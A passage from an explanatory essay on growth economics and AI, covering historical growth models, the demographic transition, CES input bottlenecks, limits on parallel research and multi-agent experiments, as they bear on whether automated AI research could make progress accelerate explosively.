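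Garfinkel proposes instead that growth rates jumped a few times, with farming and then with industry, and had no steady upward trend in between. Foragers, farmers and factory owners grew richer by such different means that one equation might easily fail to describe them all. Garfinkel also thinks Kremer overstates the role of invention, since farming societies grew partly by spreading existing crops and partly by clearing new land, which meant that the supposedly fixed input was growing. In the comments, Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, accepted much of the criticism of the data but still preferred continuous acceleration. He argued that a model with several jumps has more adjustable parameters, so it should fit better even if it is wrong, and that growth clearly accelerated after 1500, when the records are better. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting a few centuries would look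 much the same.

Current data cannot settle this disagreement. They show that growth was far faster in 1900 than in 10,000 BC, but not whether a feedback loop between population and ideas was raising it throughout that period.

Estimates of β leave the same question open. Kremer combined the historical trend with modern growth rates to obtain a λ of 1.2 and a β of 0.6, which puts r at 6. With a λ of 1 and the β of 3.1 that Bloom and colleagues estimated for the modern American economy, r is only 0.97, just too low for acceleration. But a land share of one quarter instead of one third would raise it to 1.3. Roodman's illustrative model gives fixed natural resources a share of only one tenth and also lets people build up capital and skills. Growth in that model accelerates at any β below 10, well above the 4.0 that Roodman gets when he recalculates the American figure with research measured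 by spending. In any case, a twentieth-century β may be a poor guide to how hard it was to improve farming tools in earlier centuries.

### Why the loop stopped

However population growth accelerated before 1800, the acceleration did not last. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half, as Roodman notes in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*. It slowed because people became richer and had fewer children, not because food ran out.

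Kremer explains this by dropping the assumption that population adjusts at once. If η is 3, population has to grow three times as fast as technology to keep income at subsistence. Population can easily grow that fast when technology improves by 0.01% a year. But when technology improves by 1% a year, population would have to grow by 3% a year, which is faster than world population has ever grown. Once population growth falls short of the required rate, income per person starts to rise.

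Higher income at first sped up population growth because fewer people died, but beyond a certain level it slowed growth. Kremer lists several reasons that economists have proposed: parents with higher wages give up more income when they spend time on children, women's time in particular becomes more valuable, and parents invest more in education. The average number of births per woman worldwide fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. Demographers call the shift from high to low birth and death rates the demographic transition.

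Technology could still make land feed more people, and more people could still produce more ideas. But extra output no longer led to proportionally more people, so the supply of researchers stopped growing with technology. Growth then depends on how fast the research workforce grows for other reasons, as in Charles Jones's model. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that growth theory and the demographic transition together explain both the acceleration over ten thousand years and the steady growth of income per person in leading economies over the last 150. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, interpret the historical record similarly, and argue that AI workers could restore the feedback loop because investment can increase their number.

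The steadiness of modern growth is harder to explain than its failure to accelerate. Roodman points out that American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing by an average of 1.7% a year. If income growth depended on population alone, it should have slowed. A rise in the share of people doing research probably kept it steady, but that share cannot rise forever.

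The demographic transition also shows how a forecast based on r can go wrong. A forecaster in 1900 who knew how many people better farming could feed might have calculated an η of 3, found r well above 1, and predicted endless acceleration. The calculation would have been correct about the land, but people had fewer children than it assumed. Something similar could happen in the laboratory with 10,000 chips. If a better algorithm frees some of the chips and managers use them to serve customers, the laboratory will run no more experiments than before.

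## What if the fixed input is needed alongside inputs that multiply?

In the model so far, a single fixed input supplies all the research effort, but few projects work like that. A laboratory that runs automated researchers on some of its chips also needs chips for experiments. Growth then depends on how well one input can substitute for another.

An economist who tests hypotheses with data needs a lot of arithmetic done, which either a computer or an assistant with a calculator can do. The computer and the assistant are substitutes, so a cheap enough computer makes the assistant unnecessary. But the computer and the economist are complements. As Charles Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. A faster computer reduces the time the economist spends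 waiting for results, and once that wait is gone, more speed adds almost nothing.

### A ceiling on research effort

Economists often describe such combinations with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function. Let E be the effective supply of the fixed input and N the quantity of an input that can multiply, such as automated researchers. Research effort is then

R = [w E^ρ + (1−w) N^ρ]^(1/ρ)

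The weight w, between 0 and 1, reflects the importance of the fixed input. The exponent ρ (rho) measures how easily the inputs replace each other. When ρ is 1, they are perfect substitutes and R is a weighted sum. When ρ is 0, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, E^w N^(1−w), in which every doubling of N raises R by the same percentage. When ρ is below 0, the inputs are complements. In the limit as ρ goes to minus infinity, R equals the smaller of E and N, so only more of the scarcer input raises R. For example, if every experiment needs exactly one researcher, a laboratory with room for 100 experiments gains nothing from a 101st researcher.

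Many studies report the elasticity of substitution instead, σ = 1/(1−ρ), which is below 1 for complements.

When ρ is negative, N^ρ shrinks towards zero as N grows. What remains is a ceiling:

highest possible R = w^(1/ρ) × E

With equal weights, a ρ of −0.2 and E at 1, this is 2^5, or 32. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note on AI progress, uses this example with computing power as the fixed input. However many researchers the laboratory adds, and however clever they are, research effort rises at most 32-fold. The table gives the increase for several values of ρ, starting with one unit of each input:

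| ρ | σ | Twice the researchers | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 1.38 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 1.40 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 32 | 1,000 | no ceiling |

Forethought applies the formula directly to the pace of progress, which amounts to setting λ at 1. If λ is 0.5, a 32-fold rise in effort makes progress only 5.7 times as fast.

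### How fast the ceiling rises

The ceiling in the example is 32 times E, and better technology can raise E. If the fixed input becomes ten times as effective, the ceiling rises to 320. That takes a tenfold improvement in technology if η is 1, and a hundredfold improvement if η is 0.5.

The height of the ceiling today is a static question. It determines how much a sudden flood of researchers could speed up progress. How fast the ceiling rises is a dynamic question, and it determines whether progress then keeps accelerating. Once researchers are so abundant that only the fixed input matters, the growth rate is

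(dA/dt)/A = δ (32 F A^η)^λ A^(−β)

This is the equation for a fixed input on its own, with an extra constant of 32^λ. Like a larger stock, the constant speeds everything up but leaves r unchanged.

The earlier technology with a β of 0.3, a λ of 0.5 and an η of 1 starts at 50% growth a year and blows up after ten years. With unlimited researchers, it would blow up after 1.8 years if the ceiling were 32 times E, and after 4.2 years if the ceiling were 5.7 times E.

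Much of the argument about bottlenecks in AI research mixes the two questions. Epoch AI, a research group that Forethought quotes, took a σ of 0.7 from studies of American manufacturing and concluded that a software explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. This conclusion holds only if the fixed input's effective supply stays roughly constant. Forethought replies that research needs experiments, and that as a laboratory's algorithms improve, it can run more experiments on the same chips.

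### The slowest input decides the regime

Research usually needs several inputs, which technology stretches at different rates. Give each input i an effective supply of F_i A^(η_i). For two inputs, the CES formula becomes

R^ρ = w_1 (F_1 A^(η_1))^ρ + w_2 (F_2 A^(η_2))^ρ

Since ρ is negative, both terms on the right shrink as technology advances. The one with the lower η shrinks more slowly and eventually makes up almost the whole sum. R then grows in proportion to A raised to that lower η, so in the long run

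r = λ × (lowest η) / β

The same holds for any number of complements. If some inputs also grow for outside reasons, the limiting input is the one whose effective supply grows most slowly from all causes combined.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu analyze a case in which better software multiplies automated researchers, but the computing power for experiments stays fixed and technology doesn't raise its effective supply. The lowest η is then zero, so with complements, growth can explode only if β is negative. That would mean that even a constant human workforce produced accelerating progress, which they find implausible. If ρ is zero, a weighted average of the elasticities replaces the lowest one, and if ρ is positive, the highest elasticity replaces it.

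This rule can take a long time to matter. Suppose research needs chips with an η of 1 and experts with an η of 0.5, equally weighted, with λ at 0.5 and β at 0.3. The experts' η gives a long-run r of 0.83, so growth must eventually slow. But both inputs count equally at the start, so the average η is 0.75 and r is 1.25. At a ρ of −1, growth rises from 50% a year to a peak of 55% after about five years, by which time technology has improved 16-fold. At a ρ of −0.2, growth rises for about twenty years and peaks at 81%, by which time technology has improved a millionfold. The experts determine the long-run regime in both cases, but in the second, a forecast that ignored them could still be accurate for a decade.

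Physical limits are one reason for a low η. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) compares computers with power plants. Computers became about 10^11 times faster after the Second World War, while power plants improved only modestly and face a thermodynamic limit on how much heat they can turn into work. Data may be another slow input. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) suggests that research may need information from real economic activity. If so, even a huge number of brilliant automated researchers would have to wait for the economy to generate it.

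### Needing less of the fixed input

Technology can also ease the limit set by a fixed input by taking over some of its tasks. Aghion and colleagues model research as many complementary tasks. Machines do some of them and people do the rest, and over time machines take over more.

Suppose 100 researchers cover 100 tasks, one person on each. If machines take over 50 of the tasks, the same people can put two researchers on each of the others. Nobody has become any better at a given task, and the workforce is no larger, but it now covers a smaller share of the work. With S researchers, an automated share b and plenty of machines, effective research effort is proportional to

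S × (1−b)^(−1/(1−σ))

When machines are abundant, halving the need for a fixed input raises effort more than doubling its effective supply. Doubling the effective supply of labour only doubles effort, while halving the share of tasks that people do raises it 2.7-fold at a σ of 0.3, and 64-fold at the σ of 0.83 used for the ceiling of 32. Part of the gain comes from putting more people on each remaining task, and part from having fewer tasks left that can slow down the rest.

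Trammell and Korinek derive the same effect for ordinary production. It implies that automation acts as if it multiplied labour and reduced capital, because the same machines have to cover more tasks.

A single wave of automation raises research effort once. In the model of Aghion and colleagues, growth speeds up for a while and then falls back to its old rate if β is positive. Lasting growth needs a steady flow of automation. If machines take over 2% of the remaining tasks every year and σ is 0.3, the effective size of a constant workforce grows by about 2.9% a year. With λ at 1 and β at 3, that supports technological growth of about 1% a year with no additional researchers. But if 5% of tasks always need people, the process stops when each of those tasks has twenty times as many people as at the start. With σ at 0.3, the effective workforce can grow at most 72-fold.

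Aghion and colleagues take the pace of automation as given. If better technology instead leads to more automation, the fixed workforce becomes part of a feedback loop. Tadepalli builds a model of this kind for AI research, and two growth economists have fitted one to the American economy.

### Automation in the American economy

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) assumes that production and research both consist of complementary tasks, with a σ of 0.3. In the model, firms give a task to machines once machines can do it more cheaply than people. A fixed share of the economy's output pays for research, and the resulting ideas improve machines much faster than they improve people.

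Their static results are small. If software became infinitely productive at everything it does today, which accounts for about 2% of GDP, GDP would rise by less than 1%. Infinite productivity in cognitive work worth a third of GDP would raise GDP by less than a fifth. With a σ of 0.75, the same change in cognitive work would more than triple GDP, so the result depends heavily on how easily tasks can replace each other.

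To calibrate the dynamic model, Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one at different dates. In these estimates, the automated share for American private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. From these figures and the national accounts, they calculate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs, and at least 9.5 points faster in the computer industry.

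Judging by the same figures, machines seem to have mattered mostly because they spread to new tasks. If they had kept improving after 1950 but taken over no more tasks, private business would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth. But this result depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If automation was half as fast as estimated, the minimum gap between machines and people falls to 0.1 points, and the minimum loss of growth falls to almost zero.

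Jones and Tonetti then simulate two futures. In the first, automation continues as it has in private business. Growth rises from 2% a year to only about 2.5% by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13% above its old trend. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2%, approaches 10% by 2040, and becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. These estimates are still changing, and Jones (2026), in slides also titled *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, puts growth in the second scenario at 13% by 2040.

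Φ (phi) measures the strength of the feedback in this model and plays the same role as r. It is 0.95 in the first scenario and 2.06 in the second. At 0.95, with the population growing by 1% a year, growth would eventually settle at 19%, but only after a very long time. Automated tasks account for only a little over a third of income, so a 1% improvement in all machines at first raises output by only about a third of a percent. As machines improve, their share of income falls unless firms find new tasks for them.

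Knowledge in the model initially grows by only 1% a year, so an explosion takes decades despite a Φ of 2.06. With a β of 3, the blow-up formula gives a wait of about 31 years, even if firms could build the extra machines immediately. In the simulation the wait is closer to 40 years. Much of the delay therefore comes from the slow initial growth. A technology that already improves by tens of percent a year could explode much sooner with equally strong feedback, so the paper's dates do not apply to AI software.

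Critics have mostly attacked how the model treats innovation. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that the model assumes a single stock of ideas improves every task, although firms have strong incentives to work on whichever tasks slow the rest. In the slowest-input rule, they would try to raise the lowest η. This objection is good where research can ease the bottleneck, but it has less force where the bottleneck is a physical limit or a task that people want other people to do. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, disputes the timing, expecting automation to come sooner than in either scenario and growth to reach at least 30% by 2040 as a result.

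### Can a curve fitted to small changes describe huge ones?

Estimates of ρ come from modest changes in the mix of inputs. Forethought notes that the ratio of labour to capital often varies only about twofold in such studies, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. When the number of researchers doubles, research effort rises 38% if ρ is −0.4 and 41% if ρ is zero. A difference that small is very hard to detect in economic data, yet in the table of ceilings, a ρ of −0.4 gives a ceiling of 5.7 and a ρ of zero gives none.

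Forethought guesses that ρ for AI research is between −0.2 and 0. It finds a ceiling below 10 implausible, because abundant researchers could design better experiments, run smaller ones and stop failing ones early. It adds that the usual estimates cover the effect of having more workers, but not smarter or faster ones. Its guess rests more on informed judgement than on measurement, and the existing measurements for AI conflict. Whitfill and Wu obtain a σ of 2.58 with one method and about zero with another. Forethought also suggests that the choice of ρ within its range matters little until the supply of researchers has grown about 100,000-fold. That threshold seems too high, since at a thousandfold increase the two ends of the range already give results that differ by a factor of three.

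Studies of longer periods tend to find values of ρ closer to zero, probably because firms redesign their methods around whatever is plentiful. Similarly, in Jones and Tonetti's model, σ is 0.3 for a given division of tasks, but capital replaces labour more easily once the division can change. The ceiling could therefore be low this year but much higher after research has been reorganised, which automated researchers might do quickly.

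A sceptic can answer that computers have already provided a test over a huge range. Jones and Tonetti report that a chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, while the share of income earned by computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. A falling share fits complements, but the fall is small for such a large change. If computing power grew a thousandfold relative to output during that fall, and the range of uses stayed the same, the decline would imply a ρ of only about −0.05. But computers also spread to many new uses, which may have propped up their share, since capital's share of income rises in Jones and Tonetti's model when machines take over more tasks. The data are therefore consistent with either weak complementarity or strong complementarity combined with rapid automation.

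The height of the ceiling is thus very uncertain, but how it moves does not depend on the CES curve. If doubling every input doubles research effort, and adding researchers alone cannot raise effort without limit, then the ceiling is proportional to the fixed input's effective supply. A tenfold rise in effective supply therefore raises the ceiling tenfold, even if the number 32 is badly wrong.

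## How far can research be done in parallel, and can technology raise the limit?

In the idea production function, enough researchers can achieve any pace of progress. If returns to parallel effort (λ) are below 1, the number needed rises more than proportionally with the pace, but no pace is impossible. Trammell finds this implausible and gives the example of engineers at a robot factory who are trying to make robots faster or more cheaply. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. They would have to identify possible improvements, carry them out and test them, probably over several rounds. Yet the equation implies that enough engineers could do it. If the factory's technology currently improves by 50% a year and λ is 0.5, it would take several billion times the present team.

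Better tools could shorten the work. With an accurate simulator of the production line, engineers could test many changes at once, and better robots might one day rebuild the factory much faster. Trammell calls such tools and methods parallelization technology. Usable research effort is then limited by whichever is scarcer: researchers and equipment, or the capacity to divide their work, coordinate it and combine the results. That capacity is finite at any level of technology but rises as technology improves.

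Trammell thinks that in the past the capacity for parallel research usually grew fast enough that the shortage of researchers was the tighter limit. But automated researchers could multiply a thousandfold in a short time, much faster than human ones, and a capacity that was ample for people might then be far too small.

### Four paths for growth

Trammell's report describes the possible outcomes in words. A small extension of the earlier algebra reproduces them, though Trammell's own model may differ in detail. Suppose the fixed input supports F × A^η researchers, and P × A^π of them can usefully work at once. The exponent π (pi, here not the number 3.14) is the percentage rise in parallel capacity when the technology level rises by 1%. Research effort R is the smaller of the two quantities. As long as capacity is the smaller,

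(dA/dt)/A = δ P^λ A^k, where k = λπ − β

This is the slowest-input rule again, with parallel capacity as one of the inputs. The table uses the earlier example, with λ at 0.5, β at 0.3, η at 1 and initial growth of 50% a year, and assumes that capacity is the tighter limit from the start:

| π | k | Technology level after 5 years (start = 1) | After 9 years | Yearly growth rate after 9 years | Blow-up |
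|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 32 | 100,000 | 500% | after 10 years |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 18 | 395 | 91% | after 20 years |
| 0.6 | 0 | 12 | 90 | 50% | never |
| 0.4 | −0.1 | 9 | 41 | 34% | never |

If π is at least as high as η, capacity keeps up with the number of researchers and the conventional result holds. If π lies between β/λ and η, growth still explodes, but later. If π equals β/λ, growth is exponential. Automation can then raise the growth rate once, as new researchers fill any unused capacity, but it can't make growth accelerate indefinitely. Trammell lists only these three cases, but π could also be lower. If π is 0.4, for example, growth slows from the start, even though the number of automated researchers still grows in full proportion to improvements in software.

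Trammell puts the border between explosive and steady growth at the point where capacity improves exactly as fast as the technological frontier. This corresponds to a π of 1 when the technology index is scaled so that β equals λ. The table puts the same border at 0.6 because it scales the index differently.

Usable effort cannot exceed the number of researchers, so the new limit can only weaken the feedback. A historical estimate of r below 1 therefore still rules out an explosion on fixed inputs, as Trammell notes. An estimate above 1 is no longer enough to predict one, because it contains no information about π.

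### How much spare capacity there is

The limit may not bind at first. Suppose capacity starts at ten times the current research effort. Growth then follows the unrestricted path until research effort reaches capacity. At a π of 0.8, this takes nine years, during which technology improves 100,000-fold. The blow-up then comes after 11 years, compared with ten without the limit. At a π of 0.6, the limit binds after almost seven years, and growth then stays at about 158% a year. At a π of 0.4, growth peaks at 108% a year after a little over five years and then slows. So the amount of spare capacity can matter more than π for a forecast of the next few years.

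Spare capacity matters even more if the number of researchers rises suddenly. If automation made them 1,000 times as numerous overnight, but there was only room for ten times as many as before, 99% of them would have nothing useful to do at first. Progress would be about three times as fast as before, rather than the 32 times it would be if they could all do useful work.

A low λ raises the number of researchers needed for faster progress but doesn't cap progress. With λ at 0.5 and no limit on capacity, progress ten times as fast takes 100 times as many researchers, and progress 100 times as fast takes 10,000 times as many. A rich enough laboratory could pay for either. If effort is limited to ten times its current level, both are out of reach until technology improves. A low λ and a limit are hard to tell apart in practice, because duplicated work and poor coordination, Ord's reasons for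 a λ below 1, can also make further researchers useless. The returns to adding researchers probably fade gradually instead of stopping at an exact number.

### Work that has to wait

Part of the limit on parallel research comes from the serial depth of experiments, the number of steps that must be done one after another. When a laboratory trains an AI model, each adjustment starts from the result of the last. More chips let the laboratory run more experiments at once, but Trammell points out that shortening each experiment takes a technological advance, such as faster chips.

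*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with Sudoku. In an easy puzzle, several people could fill in different squares at the same time. In a hard one, each square depends on others, so the solver must work through a long chain of deductions. A stack of easy puzzles may take as much total computation as one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the easy ones.

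Liu and colleagues formally define a problem as parallel if a circuit of reasonable size can solve it in a number of steps that grows only with some power of the logarithm of the problem's size. Otherwise it is inherently serial. Complexity theorists widely believe that some problems are inherently serial even though ordinary computers solve them efficiently. Liu and colleagues argue that simulating many interacting particles is inherently serial, which would affect any field that relies on detailed simulation. But the definition concerns the hardest cases, and they acknowledge that a parallel method may solve most cases that come up in practice, or give a good enough approximate answer.

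Trying every possible experiment at once and keeping the best result would save time, but it can require an impossible amount of hardware. Trammell considers a model with 10 trillion parameters, each limited to two values. There are 2^(10 trillion) possible models, and storing them all with today's technology would take so much space that light would need vastly longer than the age of the universe to cross it. Liu and colleagues describe the same trade-off in neural networks, where using fewer steps can require exponentially more processors.

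Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the resulting limit on speed. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, states it for N processors that share a fraction p of a job:

speed-up = 1/((1−p) + p/N)

The speed-up stays below 1/(1−p) however large N becomes. If a project would take one researcher 100 days, and ten of those days are spent on steps that must be done in order, then ten researchers need 19 days, 100 need about 11, and a million still need ten. The same formula applies if AI speeds up only some kinds of work. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, calculates that making 40% of the work 90 times as fast speeds up the whole by only about 65%. Duraisamy lists peer review as one possible bottleneck.

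Amdahl's law applies to a job of fixed size. Liang contrasts it with the view of John Gustafson, another computer scientist, that people with more processors usually take on more work instead of finishing the same work sooner. Taking on more work helps where progress consists of many separate improvements. A seed company can test thousands of crop varieties in one season, but it can't breed ten generations in that season by hiring more breeders.

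Technology can also shorten the part of research that must be done in sequence. In the running example, each time technology doubles, the next percentage gain takes about 23% more research. If serial steps limit the speed of research, growth stays steady only if each doubling also cuts the time a given chain of steps takes by about 19%. With a fixed stock of chips, that saving has to come from software, such as training methods that need fewer steps. A shortage of computing power for experiments would be a separate limit.

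### Keeping a large team useful

Even work with no serial steps needs coordination. Trammell writes that a million AI researchers are useful only if they can make plans that don't overlap, learn from each other's results, spread themselves over the promising directions and combine what they find. Software engineers call this problem Brooks's law, after Fred Brooks, who wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late project makes it later. If everyone has to keep in touch with everyone else, communication grows roughly with the square of the team's size, since 10 people form 45 pairs and 100 people form 4,950.

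An extra worker adds less and less under Amdahl's law, and can reduce the team's total output under Brooks's law. Suppose keeping up with each colleague takes 1% of a person's time. A team of 50 then does as much as 25 or 26 people who didn't need to communicate, and growing much beyond that size lowers the total. At 101 people, communication takes up everyone's time and no work gets done. A tool that halves the time each link takes raises the best size to about 100 and about doubles what the team can do, which is the effect of parallelization technology.

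However, few large organisations let everyone talk to everyone. The economist Roy Radner showed in 1993 that hierarchies are the most efficient networks for processing information (recounted in Zarov, Course and colleagues, *Avalon-M1*, 2026). Adding people to a hierarchy still shortens the delay in processing, but by less and less, because someone has to combine the partial results.

### Buying more chances

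Governments and companies have often run competing projects in parallel. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959), working at the research institute RAND, modelled whether the US Air Force should do this. Parallel projects looked most worthwhile when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, nobody knew which design was best, and prototypes were cheap compared with the whole system.

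If each design in such a project has an independent 20% chance of success, engineers who try one after another need five attempts on average. Ten simultaneous attempts give an 89% chance that at least one succeeds, and twenty give almost 99%. Running the attempts in parallel saves the Air Force the time it would have spent on failures, but it still has to wait for one attempt to finish, and even a thousand attempts would not shorten that wait.

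Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, finds that when a few projects bring in most of the value, the best number to try falls as the cost of each rises. Technology that makes trials cheaper can therefore increase the number worth running at once. According to *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), extra money speeds up crash programmes, like the one that built the atomic bomb, more easily if researchers can work on several sub-problems at once and if tests give quick results. These rules don't give a value for λ or π.

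### Experiments with AI agents

AI agents make better experiments possible, because researchers can copy the same agent as often as they like. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agensh*, at Microsoft Research, gave teams of different sizes six hours to rebuild existing programs from scratch without internet access. Agents claimed their own tasks, shared what they learnt and merged their code without a central manager. The score is the share of tests that the new program passes:

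| Agents | Mean of five programs | Pandoc, a document converter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.3% | 33.9% |
| 8 | 20.7% | |
| 32 | 26.5% | |
| 128 | 28.8% | 50.9% |
| 1,024 | | 55.1% |

More agents still helped at 1,024, though the last eightfold increase added only four points. The time taken to reach a given score is a better guide to λ than the scores themselves, because the remaining tests are probably harder than those already passed. On pandoc, 128 agents had passed 30% of the tests by the 30-minute check, 32 agents by the 60-minute check, and eight agents by the 90-minute check. Sixteen times as many agents took about a third of the time, which corresponds to a λ of roughly 0.4. Because the checks were 30 minutes apart, however, the true value could be anywhere above 0.25. The task also suits parallel work unusually well, since a finished program defines the goal and has many separate features.

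Zarov and colleagues trained copies of one language model to work as a company, with a chief executive and up to eight specialists. They calculated that a company generating the same total amount of text as a single agent reached about the same average scores in a third of the time. If nine agents take a third of the time, λ is 0.5. But if each agent writes as fast as the single agent, only about three were writing at once, on average, and most of the loss would come from waiting rather than duplicated work. The companies did not help on coding tests. On a set of longer tasks, they fell behind at first because they had to hire and plan, but overtook the single agent after about 24 minutes.

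Coordination uses extra resources even where it works. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compares several ways of organising agents and finds that teams must generate 1.6 to 6.2 times as much text as a single agent to perform equally well. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that adding agents at first makes each one more efficient, so λ can exceed 1 in small teams, but that coordination overhead later outweighs this gain.

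Research tasks give more mixed results. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with four parallel agents with the same total budget. The four did better on three tasks, by 10% to 21%, but no better at improving the training of a small language model. In both setups, agents made less and less progress as their record of past attempts grew. When the researchers deleted everything except the best solution so far and restarted four communicating agents, the next round brought a gain of 9.2%, compared with 1.4% for agents that kept their history. Much of the slowdown therefore came from how the agents worked rather than from a lack of improvements left to find. But deleting the history also helped a single agent, so at most part of the gain reflects better parallel work.

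Better organisation may help with model training too. *AutoScientists* (2026) split agents into three teams, one each for the model's architecture, training schedule and optimizer. The teams found seven improvements on a similar task where a single agent found none, although one of the seven was only a new measurement of the starting point. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents that shared their experience and had specialised roles wrote programs with running times 1.9% to 27.5% shorter than those of independent agents' programs. Compared with agents that only shared experience, the reduction was up to 33.9%. These figures imply that in at least one case sharing alone led to running times about 10% longer than no contact did, perhaps because agents that read each other's work come up with similar ideas.

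The best evidence that technology can raise the limit comes from a comparison by Zarov and colleagues. They gave their company tools to Nemotron 3 Super, a model built on the same base as theirs but without their training in teamwork. Its scores fell on 12 of 16 tests, while their own model's scores rose on 12. It therefore seems that developers can train models to work in teams. However, the researchers did not train a model on the same tasks without teamwork, so some of the difference may have another cause.

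All these teams are small next to the populations in Trammell's argument. The largest reported team is the roughly 10,000 agents OpenAI used to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Zarov and colleagues note that OpenAI did not try the problem with just one agent, and that human researchers moved agents between problems and carried ideas from one group to another. The result shows that 10,000 agents can produce something remarkable together, but it doesn't show whether 1,000 would have been enough.

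### Ways around the limit

Automated researchers could become faster instead of more numerous. Suppose a laboratory can do 100 times as much thinking and λ is 0.5. If it runs 100 times as many copies, progress becomes ten times as fast. If it runs the same number of copies at 100 times the speed, progress becomes 100 times as fast, provided they never have to wait. The lower λ is, or the tighter the limit on the number of researchers, the stronger the case for speed. But if experiments take up half of the researchers' time, thinking 100 times as fast only about doubles the pace. Faster thinking therefore helps with coordination far more than with serial depth, and it helps most in fields such as mathematics, where researchers do few slow experiments.

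Automated researchers could also choose better experiments. Trammell accepts that AI may develop this judgement, which forecasters call research taste, much faster than people can. Better judgement would raise progress per unit of effort without requiring more simultaneous effort. If each 1% improvement in technology raised this productivity by 0.2%, k would rise by 0.2, and growth at a π of 0.4 would blow up after 20 years instead of slowing down. This again risks double counting, because human researchers also learn which ideas are worth trying.

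Copies of an AI may also be much easier to coordinate than people. Returns to human research fall partly because a growing field hires less talented people and has to pay everyone more, so spending rises faster than useful effort. Identical copies avoid both problems. Trammell expects that the change from human to machine research could bring a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together, but points out that the jump would be finite. It would raise P but leave π unchanged. With enough spare capacity, the jump could still delay the limit until after most of the acceleration that forecasters worry about.

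The sameness of copies is also a weakness, because copies with the same blind spots may all overlook the same solution. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Today's AI systems are much less diverse than a human team of equal size, but Trammell expects developers will eventually be able to make them more diverse. Methods for training AI researchers to differ from one another would then be a form of parallelization technology.

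### Measuring the limit

Trammell concludes that limits on parallel work need not prevent or even delay an intelligence explosion, but that hardly anyone has studied how strong those limits are. In the proposed experiment, researchers would give larger and larger populations of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time. One candidate problem is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. Researchers would look for the point where additional agents mostly duplicate work or get in each other's way, then test how far better coordination tools move that point.

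Such an experiment would have to separate the returns to parallel effort from the growing difficulty of new ideas, which is hard to do with ordinary data because research effort and the technology level rise together. Starting every team from the same record would make the initial difficulty equal, but a larger team would get further in a day and meet harder problems, which would make λ look too low. Measuring the time each team needs to reach the same modest target would avoid most of this bias. Each agent would also need the same computing power regardless of team size, or the experiment would measure a shortage of chips.

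To estimate π, researchers would repeat the experiment at a higher technology level. If technology doubled, π would be 0.6 if the useful team size rose from 100 agents to 152, and 1 if it rose to 200. In the running example, that is the difference between steady growth and a blow-up after ten years, so the measurements would have to be precise. They would also take a lot of computing time. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025), which tests whether agents can reproduce 19 successive records from the contest, took 6,840 runs of about ten hours each.

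A longer paper by Trammell, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, suggests a second test, based on the history of the contest. Some past improvements work independently of each other, so different teams could have found them at the same time, while others work only in combination with earlier ones. If each of six improvements depended on the one before, even a huge team would probably have needed about six rounds of research to find them. Researchers could check which improvements depend on earlier ones by adding each to the original program on its own. But even an improvement that works on its own may have been hard to think of before the earlier ones, so the test could miss some steps that had to come in order.

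## Can better software stretch a fixed stock of AI chips far enough?

An AI laboratory might use some of its chips to run automated researchers, some to test new ideas and the rest to train its next model. Better software may make the chips much more productive in one of these jobs but hardly more productive in another. If the jobs are complements, whether progress keeps accelerating depends on the job that gains least.

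Forecasters usually combine chips and software into effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms run on it. Researchers measure that efficiency by comparing how much computing power older and newer methods need to reach the same capability, according to an Epoch AI newsletter post that gives only its author's views.

### What each job gains

Better software most directly helps inference, or running a trained model. If an automated researcher needs half as much computation, the same chips can run twice as many of them, so η is 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, estimates that even at the start, the chips needed to train a leading model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. Early automated researchers might be much less productive than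 this number suggests. If they had to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

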